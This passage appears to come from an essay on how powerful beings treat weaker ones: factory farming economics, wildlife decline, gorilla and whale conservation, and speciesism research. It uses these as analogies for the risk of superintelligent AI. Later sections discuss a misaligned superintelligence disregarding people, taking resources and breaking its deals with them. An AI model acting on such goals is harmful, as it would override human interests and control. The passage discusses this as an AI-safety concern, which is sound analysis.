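Breeders could change chickens this quickly because a hen has about 120 chicks a year and a cockerel can father about 1,000, whereas a cow usually has one calf. Early programmes concentrated on weight, feed use and meat yield, which were easy to measure, and skeletal defects became more common. When breeders later selected against a common growth defect of the leg bones, it became rarer, so they could correct a problem once they measured it and had a reason to care.

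Commercial records show both the gains and a recent setback. These American averages come from the National Chicken Council's *1925 to Present*:

| Year | Age at slaughter | Live weight | Feed per kg of weight gained | Died before slaughter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1925 | 112 days | 1.1 kg | 4.7 kg | 18% |
| 1960 | 63 days | 1.5 kg | 2.5 kg | 6% |
| 2012 | 47 days | 2.7 kg | 1.9 kg | 3.7% |
| 2024 | 47 days | 3.0 kg | 1.7 kg | 5.9% |

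Producers earn nothing from a chicken that dies before slaughter, so they have good reason to reduce deaths. They have less reason to prevent lameness in a bird that still reaches the slaughterhouse at full weight.

### Caged hens and confined sows

Laying hens live longer than broilers, usually more than a year. In a typical American battery cage, each hen has less floor space than a sheet of A4 paper and cannot spread her wings, build a nest or bathe in dust. The EU banned these barren cages in 2012 but still allows larger "enriched" ones with a perch and a nesting area. About 135 million EU hens, 34.5% of the flock, lived in enriched cages in 2025, according to FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026). Male chicks of laying breeds don't lay eggs and grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat, so EU hatcheries kill about 330 million a year, usually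 within a day of hatching.

A gestation crate is about 60 centimetres wide and two metres long, so a pregnant sow can stand up and lie down but not turn round. On many farms she spends most of her nearly four-month pregnancy there, then moves to another crate to give birth and nurse. Producers say that gestation crates stop sows from fighting and let workers feed each one separately, and that birthing crates keep sows from crushing their piglets. These are real problems, but farms can also reduce them with more space, bedding and staff, all of which cost money.

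### Why confinement is cheap

A barn costs about the same to build, heat and light whether it is half full or packed. Suppose these costs come to €6 per square metre for each flock. If the farmer raises *D* kilograms of chicken on each square metre, the barn adds

€6 / *D*

to the cost of each kilogram. At 39 kilograms per square metre, this is about 15 cents. At EFSA's 11 kilograms, it is about 55 cents. In FeedNavigator's *EU farming organizations aghast at EFSA broiler and hen welfare recommendations* (2023), farm groups complained that the lower limit would mean 72% fewer birds per barn. That is simply the reduction from 39 to 11.

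Farmers can make more money by crowding animals even if each animal then produces less, because they want the most profit from the whole barn. Suppose six hens in a cage lay 280 eggs each in a year, and eight hens in the same cage lay only 260 each. The hens are worse off with eight, but the cage yields 2,080 eggs instead of 1,680. If the extra 400 eggs sell for more than the cost of two more hens and their feed, crowding them is more profitable. So the lower output of unhappy animals doesn't guarantee that farmers will treat them well, as people sometimes argue it does.

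A farmer who treats animals better has to sell a more expensive product to people who can't see how the animals lived. Matthews and Sumner (2015) compared American hen houses and found that eggs from a cage-free aviary cost 36% more to produce than eggs from conventional cages. A farmer who switches alone can charge more only if shoppers notice the label, trust it and are willing to pay extra. Otherwise, the farmer loses money or sells fewer eggs, and competitors who kept their cages can expand.

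Many farmers do not have this choice. About 95% of American broilers grow on farms under contract to large companies, according to the National Chicken Council's *Broiler industry key facts*. The company typically supplies the chicks and feed and sets many of the conditions. It sells to supermarkets that compare prices and compete for shoppers. Everyone in this chain could dislike how the chickens are treated and still have a reason to continue.

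Factory farming both uses animals and disregards their welfare. Producers want the meat, and the animals' lameness is a side effect they would avoid if doing so cost nothing. As in Lo and Zhao's model of competing AI systems, kindness from some competitors does not protect the weaker party for long unless something rewards that kindness.

A law can change this by raising every producer's costs at once. After the EU limited how densely farms could keep broilers, the European Commission reported no major cost and no harm to competitiveness, in a document collected by Parltrack. But those limits were mild, and industry groups said in *EFSA Scientific Opinion on broilers on farms* (2023) that EFSA's much stricter advice would wipe out most of Europe's poultry sector. The groups have an interest in saying so, but their concern about imports is reasonable, since foreign farms that didn't follow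 the rules would have the same advantage that careless domestic farms have now.

### What people say, vote for and buy

In a 2017 Sentience Institute poll, 75% of American adults said they usually bought humane animal products. The institute's *99% of US farmed animals live on factory farms, study shows* (2019) estimates that about 1% of farmed animals live outside factory farms. Some of these shoppers may still have answered honestly. A person who buys cage-free eggs could reasonably call them humane, although the hens probably live in a barn large enough to count as a factory farm.

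Voters have often approved cage bans by wide margins. California passed one in 2008 with about 63% of the vote and a stricter one in 2018 by a similar margin. In Massachusetts in 2016, 78% voted to ban the sale of eggs, veal and pork from tightly confined animals. Many of these voters must have been buying the products they voted to ban.

A person can vote for a cage-free law and still buy eggs from caged hens without being a hypocrite. Buying cage-free eggs for a year gets about one hen out of a cage, and the shopper pays the full extra cost, while a law covers every hen. Suppose a woman would pay only a thousandth of a cent to free one hen, and cage-free eggs would cost her an extra $10 a year. She won't buy them. But a law that frees 10 million hens is worth $100 to her and still costs her only $10, so she votes for it. Even very weak concern can therefore produce a law while having almost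 no effect on what people buy.

This support shrinks when a measure more visibly threatens farms or meat. In 2022, 63% of Swiss voters rejected a ban on factory farming, and in 2024, about 85% of voters in Sonoma County, California, rejected a ban on large animal farms. Voters who want bigger cages may not want to give up cheap chicken. The meat paradox probably contributes too.

### How far has reform gone?

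Animal welfare groups have had more success with companies than with individual shoppers. Starting around 2015, hundreds of American food companies promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens, mostly by the end of 2025. The share of American hens living cage-free rose from under 10% in 2015 to about 40% in 2024, or roughly 120 million birds. Worldwide, companies had kept 89% of the cage-free pledges due by the end of 2023, according to the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition that campaigns for such pledges.

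That figure refers to companies rather than hens, and some of the largest buyers fell behind on their promises. The supermarket chain Kroger replaced its promise to go fully cage-free by 2025 with a goal of about 70% by 2030. Humane World for Animals' *Farmed animal welfare* includes a petition urging the retailer Target to keep its animal welfare promises. Cage-free barns are still crowded, although hens can walk, perch and nest in them.

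US authorities have both upheld and weakened legal protections for farm animals. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs whose mothers were tightly confined, even when the farm is in another state. In 2025, after egg prices had reached record levels, Nevada suspended its cage-free law for four months and Arizona postponed its full cage-free requirement until 2034. The US Justice Department also sued California that year, arguing that its egg rules raised prices for consumers. Although bird flu had caused most of the price rise, officials evidently considered cheap eggs more urgent than the hens' welfare.

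The EU has been slow to ban cages for farm animals. After nearly 1.4 million people signed a petition to end them, the Commission promised in 2021 to propose a ban by 2023, but it missed that deadline. On 25 November 2026 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had failed in its obligation by not updating its timetable, according to The European Institute for Animal Law & Policy's *EU Court Orders European Commission to Clarify Its Intentions on Cage-Free Reform* (2026). The ruling concerns the timetable and does not ban any cages, though a campaign described in Euronews' *Is Europe finally getting closer to banning caged farm animals?* (2026) called it a historic victory.

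The Commission plans to ban cages for laying hens as part of a wider livestock strategy (Harvey, 2026, *EU pushes ahead with plan to ban caged hen egg farming*). FarmingUK reports that a leaked draft would give existing farms 12 years to change, possibly until 2040, and would end the routine killing of male chicks after five years. The Commission expects to present the proposal on 9 December 2026, and a proposal for pigs is due by mid-2027. The United Kingdom plans to phase out hen cages by 2032, but neither its plan nor the Commission's is final.

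The leaked draft estimates that the reforms would cost producers about 0.3 cents an egg. At that rate, someone who eats 200 eggs a year would pay about 60 cents more. A farm with 100,000 hens that each lay 300 eggs a year would pay €90,000 more annually, and some farms' costs could be much higher than average. The public could therefore easily afford the reforms, but no single producer would want to make them alone.

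Alternatives to meat could avoid the problem, but they have not yet replaced much meat. Plant-based meat has about 1% of the American retail meat market, and its sales have fallen since their peak around 2021. In 2023, American regulators first allowed the sale of meat grown from animal cells. Florida and Alabama banned it the following year, partly to protect ranchers.

### Have wealth and knowledge reduced the harm?

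So far, people have mostly eaten more meat as they have grown richer. Average chicken consumption rose from 2.86 kilograms per person in 1961 to 16.96 kilograms in 2022, according to Sentient Media's *How many animals are killed for food every day*. The world's population grew about 2.6-fold over the same period, so total consumption rose roughly 15-fold. In the United States, people have eaten more chicken and less red meat since the 1960s. This may be better for the climate, but it takes well over a hundred chickens to replace the meat from one cow, so the change has greatly increased the number of animals killed.

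Wealth also makes reform affordable, and rich countries have passed many of the strictest welfare laws. But Lewis Bollard, in Open Philanthropy's *What could AI mean for animals?*, points out that humanity is already rich enough to end factory farming many times over and chooses not to. He adds that the industry quickly adopted technologies that raised output, such as antibiotics and mechanised slaughter, but mostly ignored ones that would spare animals pain. For example, egg hatcheries could avoid killing male chicks by identifying the sex of the embryo before it hatches, but few did so until governments began to require it. Bollard expects the industry to use AI in the same way in the near term. One shrimp farm used a Microsoft system to raise its output per acre by 50%, presumably by packing the shrimp more tightly.

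Greater scientific knowledge has not reliably helped either. Researchers now understand very well how fast growth damages chickens, yet Riber and Wurtz report that chickens on Danish farms walked substantially worse in 2022 than in 2016 and 2017. American broiler deaths have also risen since 2013. Some farms have improved, and 29% of Danish production now uses slower-growing breeds, but many buyers still choose the cheaper bird.

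The total suffering of farm animals depends on how many there are and how much each one suffers, though no one can measure it. If the number of animals slaughtered kept growing by 1.85% a year, the average animal's suffering would have to fall by about 17% over ten years to keep the total constant. The largest reforms so far have been for laying hens, which are far fewer than the broilers and fish that people kill each year.

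## What happened to wild animals whose land humans wanted?

Wild animals die when farmers turn a forest into a soybean field, though the farmers usually have nothing against them. Nobody replaces these animals, whereas farmers breed new chickens to replace those they slaughter. Farming takes up nearly half of the world's habitable land, mostly for grazing and animal feed, and causes most deforestation. Logging, mining, roads and towns take up additional land. The review *Circling the drain* reports that people have altered 70% of the land where plants could grow.

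People caused most of the harm described below through disregard, as a side effect of growing food and putting up buildings. But they have also killed huge numbers of wild animals for meat, oil and fur, or to protect their sheep, and the main measurements of wildlife loss do not separate these causes.

### The weight of wild mammals

*The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues, 2023) estimates the total weight of the world's wild mammals. For several hundred species, it multiplies the estimated number of animals by their average weight, then uses a model based on those species to estimate the rest. Wild land mammals weigh about 20 million tonnes in total, though the true figure could be almost twice that, and marine mammals weigh about 40 million. People weigh about 390 million tonnes, and their livestock and pets about 630 million. Pet and stray dogs alone weigh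 about as much as all wild land mammals.

The group's later study, *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), traces how this happened. In the 1850s wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as people and domesticated mammals combined. The combined weight of people and domesticated mammals has since grown to about 1,100 million tonnes, while that of wild mammals has fallen to about 60 million, according to Weizmann USA's *Protecting Our Planet*. The wild share of all mammal weight has dropped from roughly half to about 5%. The figures for the 1850s are based on limited data.

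The combined weight of marine mammals fell by about 70% over this period. If they weigh 40 million tonnes now, they weighed about 130 million then, so they account for roughly two-thirds of the total loss. Whalers caused most of their decline by killing them for oil and meat, which means it came mainly from humans using animals rather than disregarding them.

Yet only about 2% of marine mammal species died out. If humans declined as much as marine mammals did, nearly 6 billion people would die, and humanity would still count as a surviving species.

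### How fast are species dying out?

Species also died out before humans existed, so biologists compare the present rate with a background rate, which they estimate mainly from fossils. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* uses a background rate of two extinctions per century for every 10,000 species. For the 29,400 vertebrate species in that study, this gives

2 × 29,400 / 10,000 ≈ 5.9

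extinctions per century, or about 7 between 1900 and 2020. The study counts about 543 known extinctions since 1900, which is some 77 times as many.

Halving the background rate doubles that ratio. *A review of recent and future marine extinctions* gives a background rate of 0.1 to 1 extinctions per million species per year for fossil marine invertebrates, compared with the 2 used above. WWF's *Living Planet Report 2026* puts the current rate at at least 100 times the background rate.

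An extinction rate far above the background rate can still remove only a small share of species in a few centuries. In *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, Wiens and Saban (2025) found that 102 genera, or groups of closely related species, had died out since 1500. That is 0.45% of the genera that conservation scientists have assessed. About three-quarters of the lost genera lived only on islands, and the losses peaked around 1900.

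Invasive species are the main cause of extinctions on islands. Sailors who let rats and cats ashore did not plan to exterminate flightless birds, and many never knew they had done so. On the mainland, habitat loss and overhunting matter at least as much as invasive species.

The slowdown in extinctions since 1900 is encouraging, but it may be partly because the most vulnerable island animals had already died out. Extinction also lags behind habitat loss, because a few animals can survive for decades in a forest too small to sustain their population.

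### What the Living Planet Index averages

The most widely quoted figure for wildlife loss comes from the Living Planet Index, which the Zoological Society of London manages with WWF. The 2026 edition covers 35,803 populations of mammals, birds, fish, reptiles and amphibians and reports an average decline of 73% between 1970 and 2022.

The index averages the rates at which populations change, not the number of animals, as Ritchie (2026) explains in *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations*. Half of the populations are shrinking, 43% are growing and 7% are stable. Newspapers often wrongly report that the world has lost 73% of its wild animals.

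The average is a geometric mean. In its simplest form, it is the *n*th root of the product of *n* ratios, each of which is one population's final size divided by its starting size. Suppose a frog population falls from 1,000 to 10 while a goose population rises from 1,000 to 1,500. The ratios are 0.01 and 1.5, and the square root of their product is about 0.12, so the average decline is 88%. But the total number of animals falls by only about a quarter, from 2,000 to 1,510.

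The index can also hide losses. If a million sparrows become half a million and 100 otters become 200, the ratios are 0.5 and 2, so their geometric mean shows no change although there are nearly half a million fewer animals. The real index is calculated from yearly changes and gives some groups and regions more weight, but it can hide losses in the same way.

A few collapsing populations can therefore have a large effect on the average. Brian Leung and colleagues (2020) found that leaving out the 2.4% of populations with the most extreme declines turned an average fall of more than half into a slight rise. Those collapses are real and worrying, but they are not typical.

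Comparing editions is also misleading. The 2022 edition reported a 69% decline and the 2024 edition 73%, but Ritchie notes that almost none of this difference came from recent losses. The researchers had changed which populations they included, which shifted the whole trend line.

The index starts in 1970, after whalers had already removed most of the great whales. A whale population that has grown since then counts as an increase even if it is still far smaller than it was before whaling. Biomass is the better measure of the very long decline of wild mammals.

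### The gorilla problem

Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people decide. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell used "the gorilla problem" to name the question of whether people can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are. The comparison holds even if the machines don't hate anybody, because few people hate gorillas and many love them, yet gorillas have no say in where people put a farm or a mine.

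People have treated the two subspecies of eastern gorilla very differently. Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026) announced the first assessment of their recovery by the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN). Mountain gorillas had fallen to fewer than 620 in the 1980s but now number more than 1,000. Knauth (2026) reports in *Studie: Zahl der Berggorillas in Zentral- und Ostafrika gewachsen* that Grauer's gorillas, which live in the lowlands and hills of eastern Congo, have declined by about 60% in 20 years, to fewer than 7,000.

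The mountain gorillas needed much more than a law against shooting them. Martha Robbins and colleagues (2011) studied gorillas in the Virunga Mountains, on the borders of Congo, Rwanda and Uganda, between 1967 and 2008. Groups that had become used to people had their own daily guards, and vets treated their snare injuries and infections. These groups grew by 4.1% a year, while groups with only ordinary park protection shrank by 0.7% a year. At those rates, 100 gorillas would become about 330 in 30 years with the extra care, and about 80 without it. Groups were not assigned guards at random, so other differences may have contributed, but the researchers estimated that veterinary care alone could explain up to 40% of the gap.

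This care is expensive, and some people have borne far more of the burden than others. More than 200 rangers have died protecting Virunga National Park in Congo. When Uganda made Bwindi forest a national park in 1991, it evicted the Batwa, who had lived there as hunter-gatherers. Much of the money comes from tourists, and since 2017 Rwanda has charged foreign visitors $1,500 for an hour with the gorillas. In Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026), a Ugandan wildlife official credits part of the recovery to sharing this income with neighbouring communities, so that they see gorillas as a source of livelihood. The official adds that preliminary results from a new census show growth beyond the last count of 1,063.

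Mountain gorillas are therefore safer partly because they are useful for tourism, much as horses were still useful in other ways after tractors replaced them on farms. Many rangers and vets clearly care about the gorillas for their own sake, but it is hard to say how much of the protection would remain if tourists lost interest.

Few tourists have visited Grauer's gorillas, which have lived through a long series of wars. Gizmodo names civil war and mining as the main causes of their decline. Miners working far from any market hunt gorillas and other animals for food. Some of the mines produce coltan, the ore of a metal used in phones, and the people who buy those phones have probably never heard of Grauer's gorillas.

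Maria Voigt and colleagues (2018) estimated that Borneo lost more than 100,000 orangutans between 1999 and 2015. Numbers fell fastest where people cleared forest for plantations, but more orangutans disappeared from areas that were still forested, probably because people killed them.

### When does protection come?

Whales got protection late. Antarctic blue whales once numbered about 239,000, and only a few hundred remained by the early 1970s. The International Whaling Commission, through which whaling countries set their catch limits, did not ban blue whale hunting until the mid-1960s. It voted in 1982 for a moratorium on all commercial whaling, and the moratorium took effect a few years later.

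By then the moratorium cost most countries little. Petroleum and vegetable oils had replaced whale oil, and many whaling companies had closed because they could no longer find enough whales. Japan, Norway and Iceland, which still had whalers and customers, have all hunted whales commercially since. The moratorium has nevertheless helped. The IUCN moved fin whales from Endangered to the less serious category of Vulnerable in 2018, according to Discover Wildlife's *Mountain gorillas no longer Critically Endangered*.

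Several other animals have come back from very low numbers:

| Population | Low point | Recent number |
|---|---|---|
| California condors | 22 in 1982 | more than 500 |
| Humpback whales, western South Atlantic | about 450 in the 1950s | about 25,000 |
| Mountain gorillas | under 620 in the 1980s | at least 1,063 |
| Wild tigers | about 3,200 in 2010 | about 5,500 |

In 2026, WWF named tigers, sea otters and green turtles among the successes, with tiger numbers up more than 70% in 15 years (Discover Wildlife's *WWF Living Planet Report 2026 reveals "rational basis for hope"*). To save the condor, American biologists caught every remaining wild bird by 1987 and bred them in captivity.

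A table of recoveries leaves out the animals that were helped too late. Tasmania paid bounties for dead thylacines, striped marsupial predators that farmers blamed for killing sheep. It gave the species legal protection in 1936, and the last known thylacine died in a zoo 59 days later.

People do sometimes protect wild land early. In 1991 the countries that govern Antarctica agreed to ban mining there before anybody had started, though that also meant nobody had a profitable mine to give up.

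Protected areas cover about 17% of the world's land and more than 8% of the sea, even though humans could have taken all of it. But governments have mostly put national parks and other protected areas on the land that people wanted least. Lucas Joppa and Alexander Pfaff (2009) studied 147 countries and found that in most of them, protected land was higher, steeper and further from roads and cities than other land. Protecting it still helps the animals that live there, but does little for those that need fertile lowlands.

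In general, people have protected wild animals when few were left or when protection required little sacrifice. Protecting mountain gorillas did require a large sacrifice, at least from the rangers and the Batwa, but the world as a whole spends well under 1% of its income on conservation. Late protection also doesn't help the animals that have already died. By the standards of whale conservation, it would be a success if a superintelligence began to protect people only when a few hundred were left.

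### Do unequal species usually coexist?

Some people draw a much more hopeful lesson from nature. Humans could probably exterminate jellyfish but find it easier to swim somewhere else. They ignore most plankton, and they look after honeybees because bees pollinate crops. Across all the species people deal with, extermination is rare, and most relationships end in cooperation, avoidance or indifference. On this view, superior ability need not make things worse, because it makes cooperation and avoidance easier as well as killing. A superintelligence that wanted more electricity might find it easier to invent a new source than to fight people for the existing supply.

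The argument is right that power alone doesn't make extermination worthwhile. But most species in the count are small creatures, such as jellyfish, that live where people don't want to live or farm. People are large animals that use a lot of land, water and energy, so the history of other large animals is more relevant.

Wild animals fared badly, and their decline began long before industry. Our World in Data estimates that the total weight of wild land mammals fell from about 120 million tonnes to 90 million between 100,000 and 10,000 years ago. Many of the largest species, such as mammoths, died out as people spread across the continents, even though the world probably had fewer than 5 million people at the time. Climate change may have contributed to some of these losses, but the extinctions followed human arrival on one continent after another.

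Whales are a good test of the claim about ability. For most of history, people left blue whales alone because the whales were too fast to catch from a rowing boat. People began hunting them in the late nineteenth century, when steam-powered ships and explosive harpoons made it possible. Later technology helped the whales by making their oil unnecessary, but most of them were already dead.

Wolves in Europe followed a similar course. People deliberately wiped them out across much of the continent because they ate livestock. As farmers abandoned poor land and governments passed protective laws, wolves returned, and by 2022 Europe had more than 20,000. A rich society can tolerate wolves, but people still decide how much to protect them, and in 2025 the EU weakened their protection after complaints from farmers.

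Greater ability in the stronger species can therefore help or harm the weaker one, depending on whether the stronger species wants what the weaker one has and whether it finds a substitute before or after taking it. The hopeful argument relies on these effects roughly cancelling out, and the history of large animals gives little reason to believe they do.

Cooperation may also benefit only the species that are useful to people. Beekeepers have more honeybee hives than they did in the 1960s, but many wild bee species have declined. And people can coexist with a species while killing huge numbers of its members, as they do with mosquitoes.

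The ability to talk gives people one advantage over all these animals. The AI researcher Katja Grace argued in 2023 that humans don't trade with ants mainly because the two can't communicate. Ants could inspect pipes or clean narrow spaces if somebody could explain the job and agree with them on what they would get in return. A superintelligence could communicate with people, but it would still need a reason to trade for what they offered, and to keep its side of the deal when it could more easily take what it wanted.

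### Does it matter that people would build the AI?

A common objection to the gorilla problem is that humans developed from chimpanzees, whereas people will build a superintelligence. In fact, humans and chimpanzees both descend from an ape that lived several million years ago. Correcting this mistake makes the objection stronger, because developers train the AI, while no chimpanzee had any influence over what humans came to want.

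Because of this difference, nobody can predict how an AI will behave just from how humans treat apes. But the difference helps people only if developers can reliably shape an AI's goals, which they cannot yet do. If they fail, the people who built the AI will depend on its choices as much as gorillas depend on human choices.

Others reply that an AI trained largely on human writing would be close to people in its own way, perhaps closer than people are to chimpanzees, which share about 98% of their DNA with us. But closeness has not protected chimpanzees. Hjalmar Kühl and colleagues (2017) estimated that the number of western chimpanzees fell by 80% between 1990 and 2014. People cleared their forests and hunted them.

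The difference between humans and AI could also make things worse for people. Apes have expressive faces and nurse their young much as people do, which probably helps explain why some people give up comfortable lives to guard them. Humans evolved this capacity for sympathy without gorillas doing anything to bring it about, and an AI might lack it.

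## Why do infants and animals fare so differently?

Infants, pets, farm animals and wild animals are all at the mercy of adult humans, so weakness alone can't explain why people cherish some of them and eat others. Five other causes might help to explain it:

| Possible cause | Infants | Pets | Farm animals | Wild animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved drive to care for them | Strong in most parents | Borrowed from the care of infants | Seldom triggered | Seldom triggered |
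| Gain from harming them | Usually none | Little | Cheap meat, eggs and milk | Land, timber, sometimes meat or oil |
| Cost of sparing them | Very high | Moderate | Low for better housing, higher for giving up meat | Low on poor land, high on good land |
| Features that prompt sympathy | Strong | Strong, partly bred in | Present, but out of buyers' sight | Strong in gorillas, weak in most species |
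| Power to push back | Crying, relatives, courts | Owners, cruelty laws | Campaigners and some voters | Campaigners, rangers, tourist businesses |
| Usual treatment | Protection | Mostly protection | Use | Mostly disregard |

Cost alone doesn't explain the difference, since infants are the most expensive to look after and get the best treatment. The other four causes all roughly match how people treat each group, but four groups are too few to separate their effects.

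The causes also work together. Let *H* be the harm that the weak party would suffer, and *w* the weight that the strong party gives to that harm. Let *P* be the penalty that the weak party or its allies can impose, *G* the gain from harming it and *S* the cost of sparing it. The strong party spares the weak one when

*wH* + *P* > *G* + *S*.

A drive to care and features that prompt sympathy both raise *w*. Parents accept a very large *S* because their *w* is even larger, while a caged hen can suffer for a fraction of a cent because *w* and *P* are both close to zero. Nobody can measure these quantities, but we can get some idea of which ones matter by comparing pairs of cases that are alike in most respects.

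### Does intelligence protect the weak?

A newborn baby is less capable than an adult pig in almost every way, yet gets far more protection. People might still value babies for the intelligence they usually grow up to have, so psychologists have tried to separate the effect of intelligence from that of species.

Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022), in *Humans first*, asked 250 Americans which of two patients should get the only dose of a life-saving medicine. The patients were chimpanzees and mentally impaired humans, and participants read that all could suffer equally. When the human was less able than the chimpanzee, 66% chose the human and 14% chose the chimpanzee. In a second experiment, some of the chimpanzees had human or even superhuman intelligence. When the chimpanzee was more intelligent than the human, 53% still chose the human and 29% chose the chimpanzee.

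Intelligence did affect people's choices. When both patients in the first experiment were chimpanzees, 48% favoured the cleverer one and almost nobody favoured the other. But species mattered more. This is speciesism, which means giving a being's interests less weight because of its species.

Caviola and colleagues also asked about invented aliens, and about 60% of participants put humans ahead of aliens from a species of low intelligence, compared with 85% who put humans ahead of monkeys. Calling a being an animal may itself lower its standing, although participants may also have imagined the aliens as more like people. In another experiment, participants judged what an alien as intelligent as a human should do if it had to choose between saving its own kind and saving a human. Forty percent said it should save its own kind, 46% said it should toss a coin, and 14% said it should save the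 human.

These answers concern hypothetical emergencies, and nobody had to give up anything. But in *The moral standing of animals*, Caviola, Everett and Faber (2019) found that speciesism helped to predict what people donated and which foods they chose.

### Dogs and pigs

Dogs and pigs are similar in size and intelligence, but people in Western countries keep dogs as companions and pigs for food. If intelligence protected dogs, learning how clever pigs are should make people much more reluctant to eat them.

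Piazza and Loughnan (2016), in *When meat gets personal, animals' minds matter less*, gave 143 British pork eaters a description of an animal as either cleverer or less clever than a dog. The animal was a pig, a tapir or an invented creature called a trablan. Participants then rated how bad they would feel about eating it and how wrong that would be, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Animal | Described as less clever | Described as cleverer | Difference |
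|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 44 | 53 | 9 |
| Tapir | 62 | 78 | 16 |
| Trablan | 54 | 77 | 23 |

Ratings for pigs did rise in Piazza and Loughnan's study, and the differences between the three animals' increases were small enough to be due to chance, so their conclusion that intelligence made no difference for pigs is too strong. A follow-up with 117 people gives better evidence. Learning that pigs are intelligent raised participants' own concern by about 9 points, but they expected it to raise the concern of John, an imaginary bacon lover, by 30. People evidently think the information should matter more than it does when they eat pigs themselves.

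Eating an animal can also change how people see it. In *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010) found that people who had just eaten dried beef felt less obliged to show concern for animals than people who had eaten nuts. In *The effect of categorization as food on the perceived moral standing*, Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian (2011) told 80 Americans about a tree kangaroo in Papua New Guinea. Those who read that local people ate it thought it less able to suffer, even when the locals only collected kangaroos that storms had knocked out of trees. None of the participants had eaten one, so guilt can't be the whole explanation.

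People's sympathy for an animal therefore depends partly on how they use it, and also affects how they treat it. The animal's appearance and age matter too, although people still eat lamb and veal. *Why people eat animals* cites research showing that owners treat dogs with baby-like features more humanely, and that people find meat less appetising when they know it came from a young animal.

Dogs are the clearest evidence that people's treatment of an animal depends on how they use it. Farmers in parts of China and Korea have raised dogs for meat, although South Korea passed a law in 2024 to end the trade. American laboratories use tens of thousands of dogs a year, many of them beagles, which researchers favour because they are small and gentle. These dogs have the same faces and abilities as pets, but people gain something by harming them.

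### Adopted and abandoned children

Some genetic parents abandon a child whom unrelated adults then adopt. The child's face, helplessness and intelligence stay the same while the treatment changes. The change is also the opposite of what relatedness would lead us to expect.

The adults' circumstances change. Parents who give up a child often lack money or help, so the burden of care matters even where evolution has produced a powerful drive to provide it. In the formula, *S* can grow beyond what even a loving parent can manage.

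This pair shows that a baby's appeal is not enough to keep it alive. Many adults in Florence would have found the babies at its foundling home adorable, but most of those babies died. The pair doesn't separate the effects of wealth and willingness, because agencies select adopters for both.

### Whales and the substitutes for their oil

If people harm the weak for gain, whales should have become safer once other products could replace their oil. Kerosene made from petroleum began replacing whale oil in lamps after 1859. The American whaling industry did decline in the last three decades of the nineteenth century, when the market for whale oil was weak (Davis, Gallman and Gleiter, 1997, *Modern Whaling*).

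Whaling peaked a century after kerosene arrived. Our World in Data's *Global whaling peaked in the 1960s* reports that whalers killed 703,000 whales in that decade. The sociologist Richard York, whose 2017 essay the environmental website Resilience summarises, argues that petroleum sped up the killing by giving whalers faster ships. Chemists also found ways to turn whale oil into margarine and soap. A substitute for one use of whale oil did not protect the whales while other uses remained profitable.

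Whale catches fell after the 1960s, and writers disagree about why. Our World in Data emphasises that whales had become scarce and substitutes cheaper. Chemistry World's *A reminder that technological developments aren't sufficient to solve environmental problems* credits the international ban on commercial whaling. The decline before the ban must have had other causes, but the ban may well explain why most countries did not resume whaling as whale numbers recovered.

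Campaigners also affected the search for substitutes. According to Lubes'n'Greases' *Whale Oil*, a lubricant trade press article, conservation activism led the United States to ban imports of whale products in 1970, and the ban set off research into replacements for sperm whale oil. A 1980 newspaper article, *Without whale oil*, suggested that a cheap alternative might prompt other countries to "get virtuous". Lewis (2026), in *Whale Oil*, concludes that market forces were not enough without political and social change.

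The whales' history is evidence that their treatment depended both on what people gained from whaling and on the power of the whales' allies. It doesn't show how much each contributed, because scarcity, substitutes and activism all increased in the same years. The whales themselves had not become cleverer or better at resisting.

### Does the moral circle grow?

A more hopeful account is that people come to care about more beings as they learn to reason better. The moral circle is the set of beings whose interests a person or society thinks matter. The philosopher Peter Singer argues that reason drives the expansion of this circle, which has grown from family and tribe to nation and race and is beginning to include all humans. If he is right, a superintelligence might have a wider moral circle than any person or society.

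Children favor humans over animals less strongly than adults do. Wilks and Caviola (2021), in *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, asked 207 American children aged five to nine and 222 adults which of two sinking boats they would save. With one human in one boat and 100 dogs in the other, 71% of the children chose the dogs, while 61% of the adults chose the human. With one human and one dog, 35% of the children chose the human, 28% chose the dog, and the rest couldn't decide. Among adults, 85% chose the human.

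The children rated the intelligence of humans, dogs and pigs much as adults did, so they were not simply mistaken about animals' minds. They valued pigs less than dogs, and children who spent time with dogs were more willing to save them. Their answers did not clearly differ by age between five and nine, so the shift toward adult views probably comes in adolescence. Wilks and Caviola suspect that adolescents learn how adults use animals and absorb the belief that humans are special.

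*Becoming Speciesist* (Caviola, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) varied species and intelligence separately in a similar test of children and adults in the United States and Spain. Participants heard a story in which magical snow made some humans and monkeys clever and others less so. When a human and a monkey were equally clever, children favoured the human less than adults did. When the monkey was cleverer than any human, children in both countries tended to save the monkey, while adults still leaned slightly towards the human. But when Spanish participants chose between one human and five monkeys, the difference between children and adults was too small to be reliable.

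The same pattern appears in children's views about helping people. *When development constricts our moral circle* (Marshall, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which younger children were more likely than older ones to say that people must help strangers and people far away. In one study, researchers told children aged five to ten about a child who was hurt or hungry. The youngest thought that a parent, a friend or a stranger would each have to help. Older children in Germany and the United States thought only parents had to. But older children in India and Japan generally kept the broader view, and those in Uganda held it even more strongly than younger ones.

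Marshall and colleagues suggest that children learn narrower norms from adults and come to understand what people give up by helping. The second explanation matters here because it means that better understanding can reduce concern. But these studies measured what children say people should do, and a child gives up nothing by saying she would save 100 dogs. In practice, children often become more generous with age, for example by giving more stickers to strangers.

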